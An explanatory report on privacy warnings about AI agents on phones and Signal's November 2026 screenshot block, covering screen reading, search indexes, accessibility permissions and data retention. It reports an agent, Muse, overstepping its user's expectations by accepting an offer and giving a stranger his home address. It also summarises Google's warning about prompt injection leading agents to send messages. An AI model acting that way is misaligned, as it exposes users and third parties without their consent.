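# Privacy warnings about AI agents on phones and Signal's screenshot block, November 2026

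## The November 2026 warning and who gave it

AI agents carry out tasks for a user by reading information and acting in apps or accounts. By the autumn of 2026, Apple and Google had each built one into their phone operating systems, and people could install others from companies such as Meta and OpenAI. To answer a question about last week's emails, an agent has to read them. Much of the information on a phone is private, and a good part of it comes from other people, who never agreed to share it with an agent. Privacy advocates object to that access, and their objections grew louder in November 2026, when the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots in its phone apps to keep Apple's and Google's agents from reading chats.

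In November 2026 the news organisation Politico reported that privacy advocates were warning of AI agents on phones harvesting messages, photos and emails. The coverage included the claim that the danger would make "the Snowden revelations look like a joke". Edward Snowden was a contractor for the US National Security Agency who in 2013 gave journalists classified documents about the agency's mass collection of phone and internet data. It is unclear who made the comparison or which advocates Politico quoted. Signal's leaders had made similar arguments for more than a year, but that does not establish that the comparison was theirs.

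In *Mensagens, fotografias e emails*, published on 24 November in the Portuguese business magazine Executive Digest, Laranjeira (2026) wrote that agents could turn a phone into a surveillance tool and credited the warning to the people who run Signal. His headline lists the same three kinds of data as the Politico report. The article is decent evidence that Signal was one source of the warning, but it doesn't show who brought up Snowden.

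Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the app, announced the screenshot block in a blog post on Friday 20 November. *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026) summarised her account of what the agents do. They capture what is on the screen so that they can answer questions and carry out tasks for the user. Databases on the device and remote servers can then access the captured data, which Signal no longer controls. Whittaker objects that this exposes everyone in the conversation, including people who never used an agent.

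Other organisations raised the same concern within days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, had spent 2026 on a campaign called Encrypt It Already. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski (2026) called Signal's change a useful barrier against a problem the campaign had been highlighting. In Germany, heise online (2026) posted on 30 November that privacy advocates and regulators were warning about agents that Apple, Google, Microsoft and others are building more deeply into phones and computers.

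### Built-in assistants and third-party agents

A chatbot answers from what the user types, while an agent also acts, usually in a loop. It gathers information that seems relevant to the request, takes a step such as opening an app or filling in a form, checks the result, and repeats until the task is finished. Cluley, in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*, gives the example of an agent that looks at the screen and adds an event to the user's calendar. To do that, the agent has to find the date and place that friends agreed on in their conversation. So the user wants at least some of the access that worries the advocates, and Cluley acknowledges that some people will be happy with the trade-off.

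*AI Agent, AI Spy*, a December 2025 talk by Signal executives Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari, defines agentic AI as systems that offer to complete tasks by themselves and don't pause to get the user's consent. Tiwari is Signal's vice president for strategy and global affairs. The part about consent is really a criticism, because designers choose whether an agent stops to ask, and one that requires approval before every purchase is still an agent.

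A phone's built-in assistant is an agent that the maker of the operating system includes in it. Apple's is Siri AI, which has a feature named Onscreen Awareness. Android's is Gemini, whose agent features Google markets as Gemini Intelligence. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Signal sperrt Screenshots gegen KI-Agenten* that both read the screen to answer questions and do tasks. Third-party agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, come from other companies, and the user has to install them and grant them access.

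This matters because every app on a phone runs on top of the operating system. The operating system draws the app's window, stores its files, and enforces the rules that stop one app from accessing another's data. A third-party agent needs permission to get past those rules, but a built-in assistant comes from the company that wrote them.

From this, Whittaker and Tiwari argue more broadly that operating systems used to be fairly neutral managers of a device's resources, and that agents are turning them into infrastructure that pursues its own goals, controlled by the companies that develop it and not by users or app makers. Apple and Google have always controlled their operating systems, though, and a system that displays a message could always technically copy it. People trusted the companies not to. Only more recently has reading the screen become an advertised function with everyday uses.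 App makers could once assume that the system would display a message without analysing its meaning, but they can no longer assume this on a phone with a built-in assistant.

### Why encryption ends at the screen

Signal protects messages with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the devices of the people in a conversation read them. If Ana writes to Ben, her phone scrambles the text using a key that Signal's servers do not hold. The servers pass along the scrambled text, and Ben's phone unscrambles it. Someone who taps the network or seizes a server gets scrambled text and perhaps some metadata, such as who contacted whom and when.

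The app must then display the message as ordinary text so that Ben can read it. Encryption protects the message only while it travels between the two phones, which engineers call endpoints. An agent that reads Ben's screen can therefore get the text without a key, even if Signal's encryption works perfectly.

Endpoints were a weak spot long before agents. Spyware can read messages there, as can a thief with an unlocked phone, and Ben could always take a screenshot and pass it on. But a spy has to target Ben and get into his phone, and Ben has to decide to take the screenshot. A built-in assistant can capture Ana's messages because Ben asked an innocent question about something on his screen. Nobody needs to intend Ana any harm, and Ben may not realise that he has shared her words.

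Whittaker has called this sort of access a backdoor. In June 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* that she had used the word for agents in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In computer security, a backdoor is usually a hidden way around a protection, left there on purpose. An assistant that its maker advertises is hardly hidden, and it leaves the encryption intact. The word fits the result better, because software outside the messaging app ends up holding the decrypted text. Whether a company or a government can then get that text depends on where the software processes and stores it.

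Ana can't protect the conversation just by being careful with her own phone, because Ben's phone holds a full copy. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* discusses whether users can protect a conversation when the people they write to have switched on an assistant. Encryption alone doesn't protect it in that case.

The risk rises quickly with group size. If each member's phone independently had a one-in-ten chance (a made-up figure) of running an assistant that reads the chat, the chance that at least one phone in a group of ten does so would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. In a group of thirty, it would be about 96%. The real rate could be far lower, and many assistants will read a given chat rarely or never. Still, for any rate above zero, each new member adds to the risk, and even the most cautious person in the group can do nothing about it alone. Reuter (2026)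 concluded in *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, written for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, that no one can vouch for the privacy of a chat once assistants read along. He considered the problem more fundamental than Signal's new measures.

### The warning from 2025 to 2026

Reuter also remarked that Signal was issuing this warning "once again". An earlier warning concerned computers. Cornelißen recounts that in 2025 Signal blocked screenshots of its Windows app to prevent Recall, a Microsoft feature that keeps a searchable record of what has been on the screen, from storing messages. Recall was one feature on one company's system, and a single app could more or less block it.

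Whittaker widened the complaint to AI agents in general in an article for The Economist in September 2025, where it also reached readers who don't follow computer security. Two months later she gave a stronger warning, which Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging*. She also thought neither consumers nor businesses were ready for the security and privacy risks. It made sense to include businesses, because a company whose staff use agents exposes its customers' and partners' correspondence as well as its own.

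The December 2025 talk added the argument about operating systems. It also drew a friendly objection, which makes the danger look harder to contain because it questions one of the remedies. Internet Safety Labs, which produces safety labels for apps, agreed with Whittaker and Tiwari that companies must be open about what their agents do, but doubted that openness would achieve much. It expected so many disclosures that today's privacy policies would seem short by comparison. It also pointed out that agents behave probabilistically. The same request can lead to different actions on different occasions, so a disclosure written in advance is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

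In January 2026, Whittaker was more specific about access in an interview with Emily Chang at Bloomberg House in Davos. She called the deeper integration of agents into devices "pretty perilous" for encrypted services. According to The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026), she reasoned that an agent acting for somebody needs access to the apps that hold things like credit card data and contacts. A messaging app is another store of useful information. She added that whatever the agent keeps in its context window is at greater risk of compromise. A context window is the text a model can take into account at one time rather than a permanent store, but its contents can still be exposed. An agent working on one errand may have a bank detail, an address and a private message there together, and an attacker who reaches the agent reaches all of them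 without having to break into each app.

Up to this point, nearly all the arguments had come from Signal's own executives. In March 2026 the American campaign group Fight for the Future started a petition called *AI SNITCHES*. Its letter is addressed to Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including companies that make agents but no phone operating system, and calls for agents that shield Signal messages from bad actors. *AI SNITCHES* also describes US immigration agents scanning faces, and a government that scrapes and subpoenas everything from social media posts to driving habits. Whittaker's Davos remarks had dealt with what an agent can reach and how an attacker might exploit it. The campaigners fear officials who demand the data, because good security cannot protect the records a company holds from a valid subpoena.

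The "backdoor" remark followed in June, in the same report where Whittaker said that chatbots are not sentient and "are not your friends". The two points support each other, since someone who thinks of an assistant as a friend will probably give it more than they would knowingly give the company that runs it.

### Signal's stake in the question

Signal's November 2026 blog post again used the phrase "existential threat", but more narrowly than Nolan's headline, which had applied it to secure messaging apps in general. The blog post, as Smalley quotes it, describes a threat to Signal and to its ability to "responsibly uphold our mission".

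That statement is frank about Signal's own interest. People choose Signal because it promises that nobody outside a conversation can read it. If they come to believe that their phones undermine that promise, good encryption will not be enough to keep them using it. Signal is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who would profit from the warning, but it needs users and donations. Apple and Google also run messaging services, so Signal is criticising competitors.

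This should count very little against the warning's account of the mechanism. Anyone can confirm that a message has to be readable on the screen and that built-in assistants read screens; Apple and Google promote the feature. The claims about scale depend much more on the speaker's judgement, because calling agents an existential threat, or ranking them above the Snowden disclosures, means predicting how much data they will collect and what companies and governments will do with it. That is one reason it would help to know who the speaker was.

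The support from EFF and Fight for the Future adds some credibility, since neither runs a messaging app. But they are hardly neutral, because both campaign for encryption and the AI Snitches letter describes approvingly how people turn to Signal for safety. Cluley's article appeared on the blog of Bitdefender, which sells security software. Data protection regulators would be more independent than any of these sources, but heise online's post named none.

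## How phone agents get at messages, photos and emails

Apple and Google describe much of this access on their own websites, so readers can check a good part of the warning without relying on Signal. An agent can read the screen and use data the operating system already gathers, such as a search index or incoming notifications. Some agents work through online accounts that the user connects, and Signal says some use permissions intended for disabled people's software. The evidence is much better for some of these routes than for others.

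The warning, as Politico reported it, uses the word "harvest" for all of this. The word suggests collecting data in bulk and storing it for later. It fits an agent that copies ten years of email to a company's servers much better than an assistant that looks at one message because its owner asked about it.

### Reading the screen

Siri AI reached iPhones on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27. Apple (2026) announced that day that its abilities include Onscreen Awareness, which lets the user ask Siri about whatever is on the display. A related feature, Visual Intelligence, similarly lets the user ask about something they are looking at on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple presents both features as responding to requests, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Siri monitors the screen between questions.

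It has become easier to open Siri without quite meaning to, though. In *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (2026), Klosowski points out that once Siri AI is on, Siri shares one interface with Spotlight, the phone's search box. Someone who pulls down on the screen to find a contact also opens Siri. That doesn't mean every search captures the screen, but people may not always notice which of the two they are using.

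MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026), based on a test version from June, describes asking Siri about images on the screen. Apple's announcement does not make clear whether Siri gets a picture of the whole display, the text from it, or both. Signal's remedy works by stopping screenshots, so its developers evidently think a picture is involved.

Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a legal text dated 26 October, describes Siri AI as something the user enables and says that its answers may draw on information from apps on the device. The text does not mention Onscreen Awareness, the feature that Signal objects to most. At launch, neither users nor app makers could block Onscreen Awareness, according to *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of EFF's and Apple's texts by the anoni.net community. Apple added a list of excluded apps in October.

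Fewer people can use the feature than the headlines imply. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* still labels Siri AI a beta and requires an iPhone 15 Pro, a 15 Pro Max or a model from the iPhone 16 onwards. It launched in English, and the October update added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, according to Apple's release notes as cited in anoni.net's English digest, *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026). Apple does not offer it on iPhones or iPads in the European Union or mainland China. Someone in Lisbon who read Laranjeira's article therefore can't use Siri AI on their own iPhone, even though it now works in Portuguese, but it can still access messages they send to a cousin in Brazil who uses it.

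On Android, Gemini can read the screen when the user taps a button or when it infers that a question is about the screen. Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app* explains that when the user opens Gemini over another app, small buttons appear above the chat box. Tapping one uploads what is on the screen or in the open file, which for a PDF may well be more than the visible page. After tapping "Ask about…", the user still has to send a question. The other buttons submit the content immediately unless the user has turned that off.

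Google calls the inferred version Intelligent Screen Context. When it began to appear on phones, Android Authority reported that Gemini would try to detect when a question was about the screen and then take a screenshot with no further action from the user. Before that, people had to press a button marked "Ask about screen". Suppose Ben has his chat with Ana open and asks Gemini when a café closes. If the café's name appears in the chat, Gemini might reasonably treat the chat as relevant and read it, even though Ben didn't ask it to.

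Google's help page lists one switch for text from the screen and another for screenshots. The difference matters to a cautious user because a screenshot shows the photos and faces in a chat as well as its words. The page does not give the default for either switch. By late October the arrangement had changed. According to anoni.net's Chinese digest, Klosowski checked the menus and found the option "Use screen and app data", which applies to every app or to none. Inferred reading works only in English. Google offers it on Android phones and tablets without naming models, so it probably runs on far more devices than Apple's feature.

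Even the inferred kind of reading happens only after someone asks a question, whereas Microsoft's Recall recorded the screen whether or not anyone asked it anything. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, calls the two problems similar, and Signal does lose control of the text in both cases. But a system that records all day captures far more than one that takes a single screen per question, and her description of agents that "scan" the screen doesn't distinguish between them.

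Gemini can also open screens by itself, which Google calls screen automation. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* gives examples such as booking a ride or reordering a coffee. The user names a task, and Gemini opens the app in a virtual phone that runs in the background, reads the screen and presses the buttons. The user can watch or take over at any point. Gemini needs permission to read and operate other apps' screens, which the user can set to "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". As of June, Google limited the feature to adults in the United States and South Korea, to English, and to the Pixel 10 and Samsung Galaxy S26 ranges, and excluded the Pixels in South Korea.

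Google limits screen automation to selected apps. Its examples are rides, food and groceries, not private chats, and it advises against using the feature for tasks that involve sensitive information. It also warns of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an agent in a web page, an email or an app's content. One of its examples is an instruction that makes the agent send messages through an app's chat function. The phone's owner sets off ordinary screen reading, but when an agent can also act, a stranger who wrote the text on the screen may be able to make it disclose information. Google says Gemini is meant to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, but that its safeguards don't guarantee protection.

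The documented features capture what is on the screen when someone asks for help, so "harvest" is a poor word for most of this access. They tend to take more than the question needs, because a capture of a chat includes the messages around the useful one and the sender's name. Someone who asks many questions a day could share a lot this way, but nobody outside the companies seems to know how often people do.

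### A disappearing message and a calendar entry

Signal offers disappearing messages, which the app deletes from every phone in the conversation after a time the users choose. Suppose Ana sends Ben the address where a friend is staying after leaving a violent partner, and sets the message to disappear after an hour. Ben has turned off the screenshot block or hasn't updated Signal yet. With the message open, he tells his assistant, "Put this in my calendar for Saturday."

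The assistant needs the screen to work out what "this" refers to, so it reads the display. It receives the address, along with Ana's name and the rest of the visible conversation. The model picks out the place and the day, and the assistant creates a calendar event. An hour later, Signal deletes the message from both phones as scheduled, but the address is still in Ben's calendar. Signal can't detect or remove it, and Ana has no way of knowing it's there.

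If Ben's calendar syncs with an online account, the copied address goes there too, and anyone who shares the calendar can see it. According to Apple's privacy text, the phone also keeps a history of a user's interactions with Siri, which may include the request. If Ben later connects a third-party agent to his calendar, that agent can read the address without accessing Signal.

Ben could have typed the address into the calendar himself, and Ana would have been no better off, because disappearing messages don't protect against a recipient who keeps notes. But he would have copied only the address, and he would probably have noticed that he was keeping something Ana wanted gone. With the assistant, he doesn't have to notice, and it reads the rest of the screen as well. Signal's complaint is therefore much stronger about what Ben never meant to share than about the entry he asked for.

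### Search indexes, notifications and files

An agent that reads the screen can see only what somebody has opened, so it needs another method to find an old email. Apple advertises that Siri AI understands "personal context" across messages, emails, photos and more, and MacRumors reported that the company had rebuilt the phone's search index for it. An index is a record, made in advance, of what each item contains, so the phone doesn't have to open every email for each question. To answer "Who did I have lunch with two Tuesdays ago?", one of the sample questions MacRumors listed, the phone has to have gathered the information beforehand.

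Apple's privacy text gives a fairly full list of what Siri learns from to make suggestions: the user's browsing history, emails, messages, images, notifications and contacts, and information that other apps have "donated or contributed". An app donates information when its developer has written code to pass it to the operating system. A developer who doesn't want to hand over chats can leave that code out, so Signal has some control over this route that it lacks over screen reading. Apple also says that the learning happens on the phone, and that it does not store these suggestions on its servers or share them with other companies' apps.

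According to anoni.net's Chinese digest, iOS 27.2 extended Siri AI's access to photos attached to messages, the names of people invited to calendar events, voicemail, and the browsing history and reading list in Safari, Apple's web browser. Siri AI can also remember earlier conversations with the user. Somebody who switched it on in September and installed the October update therefore gave it access to more than they had agreed to. Invitees' names and voicemails are also largely other people's information.

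"Harvest" describes the index better than screen reading, because an index gathers data in bulk and ahead of time, and most of that data will never come up in any question. By Apple's account, though, nobody takes the data off the phone. A thorough index that stays on a phone is not very different from the search box that phones have had for years. The privacy problem depends on how much of the indexed data the phone sends to a server when the user asks a question.

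Google has users connect apps to Gemini one by one in a list. According to the Chinese digest, Klosowski approved of the list being opt-in but found it hard to get to. Google says in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* that Android can now fill in forms with details from connected apps, but only if users opt in. Signal doesn't support Gemini's app access and isn't in the list, and Gemini cannot read its messages directly.

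Gemini can still reach Signal messages through notifications. The list also contains an entry named Device Assistance, which lets Gemini read notifications when it is turned on. A notification from a messaging app often shows the sender's name and the beginning of the message, or all of it if it is short. This text arrives without the user opening the app or looking at the phone. Gemini needs Device Assistance for basics such as setting a timer, so Klosowski suspects that most people already have it on. He is describing what Gemini is able to do, and it isn't clear whether it reads notifications as they arrive or only when somebody asks about them. "Harvest" would be a fair word only if it reads them as they arrive.

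File access is the least certain part of Signal's case. Whittaker mentions "more sneaky" methods that agents could use, such as retrieving content through the device's file system, but she does not report that Signal has seen this happen. A third-party agent would need a security flaw or the operating system's help to get at Signal's files, though a built-in assistant might not. Such methods aren't needed when a user saves a photo from a chat to the photo library. The photo is then outside Signal's storage, and Apple openly includes photos in what Siri AI can search.

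Signal's developers spent several months investigating how agents on Android and iOS get data from apps. Whittaker hasn't said that they caught one reading Signal's files, though she would have had every reason to announce it. Her silence is only weak evidence that agents don't do this, because she also complains that documentation is scarce, and investigators may not know where to look. EFF made a similar complaint about Gemini and Apple's AI features before Apple introduced its excluded apps list. It couldn't always find clear answers about who had access to the data and what they could use it for. Both organisations looked hard and couldn't work out the limits from what the companies publish, although the two do agree about most things.

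### Accounts the user connects

Muse and Dots are phone agents only in a loose sense. KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press report from October 2026, explains that both run on dedicated computers in the cloud. The phone is one place from which users can give them instructions. If someone connects an email account, the agent can work with the mail on the provider's servers, regardless of whether the phone is on or what it is displaying. Blocking screenshots in a messaging app doesn't affect this access, but the access poses little risk to the app's messages unless they have ended up in the email account.

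Once a user connects an account, the agent can act without any further request, even while the user is doing something else. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card also has access to all the past transactions, and takes them in within seconds. The same is presumably true of a mailbox. Someone who connects one so that an agent can find a flight booking may also be giving it access to twenty years of emails from friends, doctors and former employers.

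KSL reported in mid-October that downloads of the Muse app had soared since its launch in September, but it gave no number, and people who download the app may not connect their email to it. At the time, OpenAI had only recently released Dots. People can use them in ChatGPT and in workplace platforms such as Slack and Microsoft Teams.

The best-documented mishap so far happened to Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto. In late September, as an experiment, he let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard. Muse accepted a stranger's offer, gave him Robb's home address and, when he arrived outside the house late at night, sent him a message from Robb's account saying "Yep, I'm here!" All of this happened within a day and without Robb's knowledge.

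Robb had put his address in a template for Muse to use in replies to buyers; Muse had not taken it from his emails or photos. He had also chosen "always allow" when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile. Meta told him that Muse had disclosed the address because of those permissions. He had assumed that Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or giving out his address. For another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, a pricing error that Meta acknowledged. Robb afterwards disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but says he might try it again.

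This is a single case that Robb has told widely on social media, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. The agent used information its user had given it, for roughly the purpose he had in mind, so this wasn't harvesting. The problem was that he consented once, in general terms, and the agent treated that as consent to something he would have wanted to decide for himself. A prompt before each disclosure would have prevented this, but it would also have made Muse more annoying to use, which is presumably why people choose "always allow".

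Some security professionals avoid the risk altogether. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert quoted in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would love help with his paperwork but won't let Muse, Dots or similar products into his email, bank details or health records. He thinks the companies rushed the products out, and that an agent could exceed its instructions or someone could manipulate it. Robb's experience is a mild example of an agent exceeding its instructions.

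For connected accounts, "harvest" is a nearly accurate description of how much data the agent can access. The access covers whole archives, which the agent processes on a company's computers instead of on the user's phone. The word is less fair about consent, since Meta says that Muse asks for access and learns from public information and what people choose to share. That reasonably addresses the user's consent but not the consent of people who wrote to the user, because Meta didn't ask them and most of them will never find out.

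### Accessibility permissions

Android has a permission that lets one app read the text and controls in other apps and operate those apps. It exists for tools that have to work in every app, such as software that reads the screen aloud for blind people or presses buttons for people who can't use their hands. On the iPhone, Apple has generally kept such powers for its own tools, such as the VoiceOver screen reader.

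This is a more convenient source for an agent than a screenshot because no model has to extract the text from an image, and labels identify elements such as buttons and message boxes. The user grants the permission once in the settings, and it applies to whatever app is open until they withdraw it. Because the permission also covers operating apps, an agent could in principle open a chat and scroll back through months of messages without the user asking it anything first.

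Signal is the only source for the claim that phone agents use this route. Whittaker writes that people are encouraged during setup to grant "deep permissions" to third-party agents, such as Muse, and that in many cases "these agents" use accessibility settings. She doesn't quite say that Muse is one of them, although most readers will take it that way. She names no other product or operating system and gives no technical details. The claim is plausible, because an agent operating other companies' apps needs some way to see and press their buttons. But the permissions in Robb's case concerned his Marketplace profile, and nothing in the report on it suggests that Muse was reading his phone's screen.

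Apple said in October that it would add controls to macOS because agents were gaining broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding it, according to the report on KSL. This shows that Apple takes the concern seriously, but not that the same thing happens on an iPhone, since Mac software generally has more freedom than phone apps to reach other programs' data.

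Whittaker calls the use of accessibility settings a "skeleton key", and it is hard to see how to deny this access to agents alone. A screen reader needs every word of a private chat so that a blind user can read it. An agent with the same permission gets the same words, and the operating system can't tell from the request what the app will do with them. If Google made the permission harder to obtain, disabled people would be the first to suffer. Google could instead vet the apps that request it, but that would mean trusting Google to judge its competitors' agents, while its own Gemini is exempt because it has a separate permission to read and operate other apps.

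The word "harvest" would fit this route better than any other on the phone itself, because it allows continuous reading across every app without a request. Whether any popular agent reads this way is unknown. To find out, someone would have to install Muse on an ordinary Android phone, record which permissions it asks for, and watch what it reads and sends while the owner uses other apps.

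## Where captured data goes and who can obtain it

An agent that reads a message may process it on the phone or send it to a company's servers, and the company may then discard it within seconds or keep it for years. Whittaker writes that a built-in assistant makes Signal data accessible to "whatever local database or remote server" it is using at that moment. That is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a search index that stays on the phone from a chat log that a company's reviewers can read. If Ben's assistant reads Ana's message, her risk depends a great deal on which of these the message ends up in.

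### What each company keeps

The table shows where data captured by four agents goes and who can obtain it, as of early December 2026. It relies mainly on an Apple privacy statement dated 14 September, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), and OpenAI's help pages as quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

| | Siri AI | Gemini | Muse | Dots |
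|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the processing happens | On the phone in many cases, otherwise on Private Cloud Compute servers | Prompts and shared screens go to Google | A dedicated virtual computer in Meta's cloud | A dedicated computer in OpenAI's cloud |
| How long the company keeps the data | Private Cloud Compute keeps nothing after it answers | 18 months by default, 72 hours with history off, up to three years for reviewed chats | No period in Meta's launch documents | No fixed period |
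| Whether people may review it | Only if the user opts in to help improve Siri | Yes, a subset of chats | Not stated in the launch documents | Unclear for Dots |
| Whether it trains models | Private Cloud Compute uses requests only to answer them | Yes, unless the user turns history off | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user turns the setting off |

Apple makes the strongest promises. When a request needs a larger model than the phone can run, the phone sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, where Apple says it has no access to the data. Apple may record the request's approximate size, the features it used and how long it took, but says it doesn't link these details to an account. Users can turn on a log of the requests their phone has sent to these servers. According to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, Apple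 says outside researchers can inspect the servers. Whittaker's complaint that agents store what they capture therefore doesn't apply well to Apple's servers.

The new Siri app lets people return to old conversations, which Apple says it keeps on the device and in end-to-end encrypted iCloud storage, as TinyCore Studios (2026) reported in June. If a user asks Siri about a message someone sent them, some of that message may remain in the saved conversation.

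Apple has also begun to use Google's servers for some AI features. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features* reports that Apple asks for permission with a popup, and that Private Cloud Compute originally ran entirely on Apple's own servers. Only Ben sees the popup, so Ana isn't asked for permission.

Google collects far more, including the contents of screens, contacts, and call and message logs. Human reviewers see some chats, which Google disconnects from the user's account before passing them to contractors. Google keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years, even if the user deletes the conversation. It advises people not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. That advice is much harder to follow when the assistant takes text from the screen than when the user types a question. During screen automation, Gemini takes screenshots that can include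 anything visible in the app, and reviewers may see those too if the user's history is on.

Reports in November 2026 correctly said that Google keeps Gemini chats for a time even with history off. When the history setting, called Keep activity, is off, Google still saves chats for 72 hours, partly so that Gemini can use the last day's conversation as context and partly for safety and in case of a system failure. Google doesn't train models on these chats unless the user sends feedback. Feedback can include the previous 24 hours of chats, with any files and content from connected apps, and Google may keep all of that for up to three years.

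HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection* described the same 72-hour period when Google first let Gemini work with phone and messaging apps while history was off. Google said at the time that nobody was reviewing such chats. Its current notice allows human reviewers to help "protect Google, our users and the public" even when history is off. Either the policy has changed or the earlier statement referred only to reviews for improving the product.

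Turning history off also disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, so anyone who wants Gemini to search their email has to leave history on. The people most likely to have their correspondence stored for 18 months are therefore those who give Gemini access to their email.

Muse keeps a user's data on that person's own virtual computer. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that limited data leaves it when necessary for running the model and for telemetry (technical reports on how the system is working). Meta says it doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems, but it trains on them by default, as Fried (2026) points out in *Meta's new motto*. Singleton, a Meta vice president, acknowledged in Wired's launch report, reposted by Fast Feed, that policy bars the company from looking at users' Muse data but that looking would still be technically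 possible.

Dots are harder to assess. OpenAI's training setting covers both the actions a dot takes and data from connected apps. In its privacy policy, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, OpenAI promises to keep personal data only as long as it needs it for the service or other legitimate purposes, but sets no fixed retention period. It does set a limit for temporary chats in ChatGPT, where it may keep a copy for up to 30 days. It is unclear whether staff read what dots collect, though Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, recalls an earlier report that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations.

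Users currently can't view or delete the individual memories a dot has formed. They can stop it sharing memories with ChatGPT, but it keeps what it already has. The campaign group Privacy International worried in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* that agents would store people's data beyond their reach. Because users can't inspect a dot's memory, they also can't tell their friends what it has stored about them.

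### Confidential computing and Signal's objection

Ordinary encryption protects data while it travels or sits in storage. A server usually has to decrypt the data to work on it, and then whoever runs the server can read it. Confidential computing uses special hardware to prevent that. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes such a system, which the company built so that WhatsApp users could have unread messages summarised without Meta seeing them.

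Suppose Ben's phone sends a chat to a server of this kind. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The server's processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that other software on the machine can't read. That includes the operator's own management software.
2. Before the phone sends anything, it checks what is running there. The processor supplies a signed record of the hardware and the program, and the phone compares it with versions it trusts. Engineers call this attestation, and AMD's *From Risk to Resilience* (2026) places it before any sharing of data.
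3. If the record matches, the phone encrypts the chat so that only the protected area can unlock it.
4. The processor decrypts the data as the program reads it from memory, and encrypts it again when the program writes it back. In a position paper that sets out this cycle, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI notes that the key is specific to the program running at the time. An administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data.
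5. The program sends the encrypted summary to the phone and discards the chat.

The program discards data because its developers wrote it to, not because the hardware forces it to. The phone relies on attestation to confirm that the server is running the program they published, but that check is only as good as the measurements behind it. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, advises developers to measure all critical data and never trust anything they haven't measured, because a server could otherwise pass inspection and then load a file that changes what the program does.

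Whittaker objects that the technique lets providers decide how far any privacy guarantee extends, though she doesn't claim that it fails. A provider chooses which requests go to protected servers, what the program does with them, and whether to offer the protection at all. Meta has promised a version of Muse, called Confidential VM, that encrypts the whole virtual computer with a key only the user holds, but at launch it said only that this would come later in 2026. A provider can also change the arrangement after people have bought the phone, as Apple did by moving to Google's servers for some features. Signal has no say in these decisions, although the servers may process its users' messages.

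She is right about who holds the power, but attestation limits how a provider can use it. A company that quietly swapped in a program that kept users' chats would risk failing the check on millions of phones. Moxie Marlinspike, who built Signal, seems to think a provider can bind itself in a similar way. He runs Confer, an AI chat service whose conversations he says he can't read, and according to Constantin, he thinks the big laboratories could build a private service too. Ana would be considerably safer if Ben's assistant used a server like that, even though neither she nor Signal chose it. The server wouldn't protect the address in Ben's calendar, which the assistant put there after the processing was over.

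### Who could obtain the data

The company that runs the agent is the most obvious party that could obtain captured data, but access varies by company. Google routinely reviews some chats, while Apple says it has no access. Marlinspike compares talking to a chatbot to "a huge group chat with many, many more people". The comparison fits a service whose reviewers may read chats and whose owner trains models on them, but not a request that a phone handles by itself.

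A government can use a legal order to get data from a company, but only data that the company has and can read. Google tells European users that it will process Gemini data to meet an enforceable government request. Suppose the police are investigating Ana. Signal can't give them her messages, but if Ben asked Gemini about their chat with his history on, Google may hold part of it for 18 months. With history off, the ordinary copy should be gone after three days. If Ben had asked Siri instead, Apple should have nothing on Private Cloud Compute to hand over and couldn't read end-to-end encrypted Siri history in iCloud, so the police would probably need his phone. Meta could technically read what is on Ben's Muse computer. Confidential VM should prevent that, which would make an order served on Meta much less useful.

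The retention period therefore matters more to Ana than most of the settings on Ben's phone, but she cannot find out how long it is.

Somebody holding Ben's unlocked phone could always read his chats, but an agent makes the search quicker. A jealous partner can ask what Ana has said about Saturday without scrolling through months of messages. Agents also create new records that can outlast the original messages. The Siri app has past conversations, a Google account may have Gemini history, and Dots has an Activity view that lists what the dot has done. A thief who gets into an OpenAI account might also find the dot still signed in to websites, because logins the user has approved last until the session expires. Users can end those sessions by clearing the cookies in the dot's browser settings.

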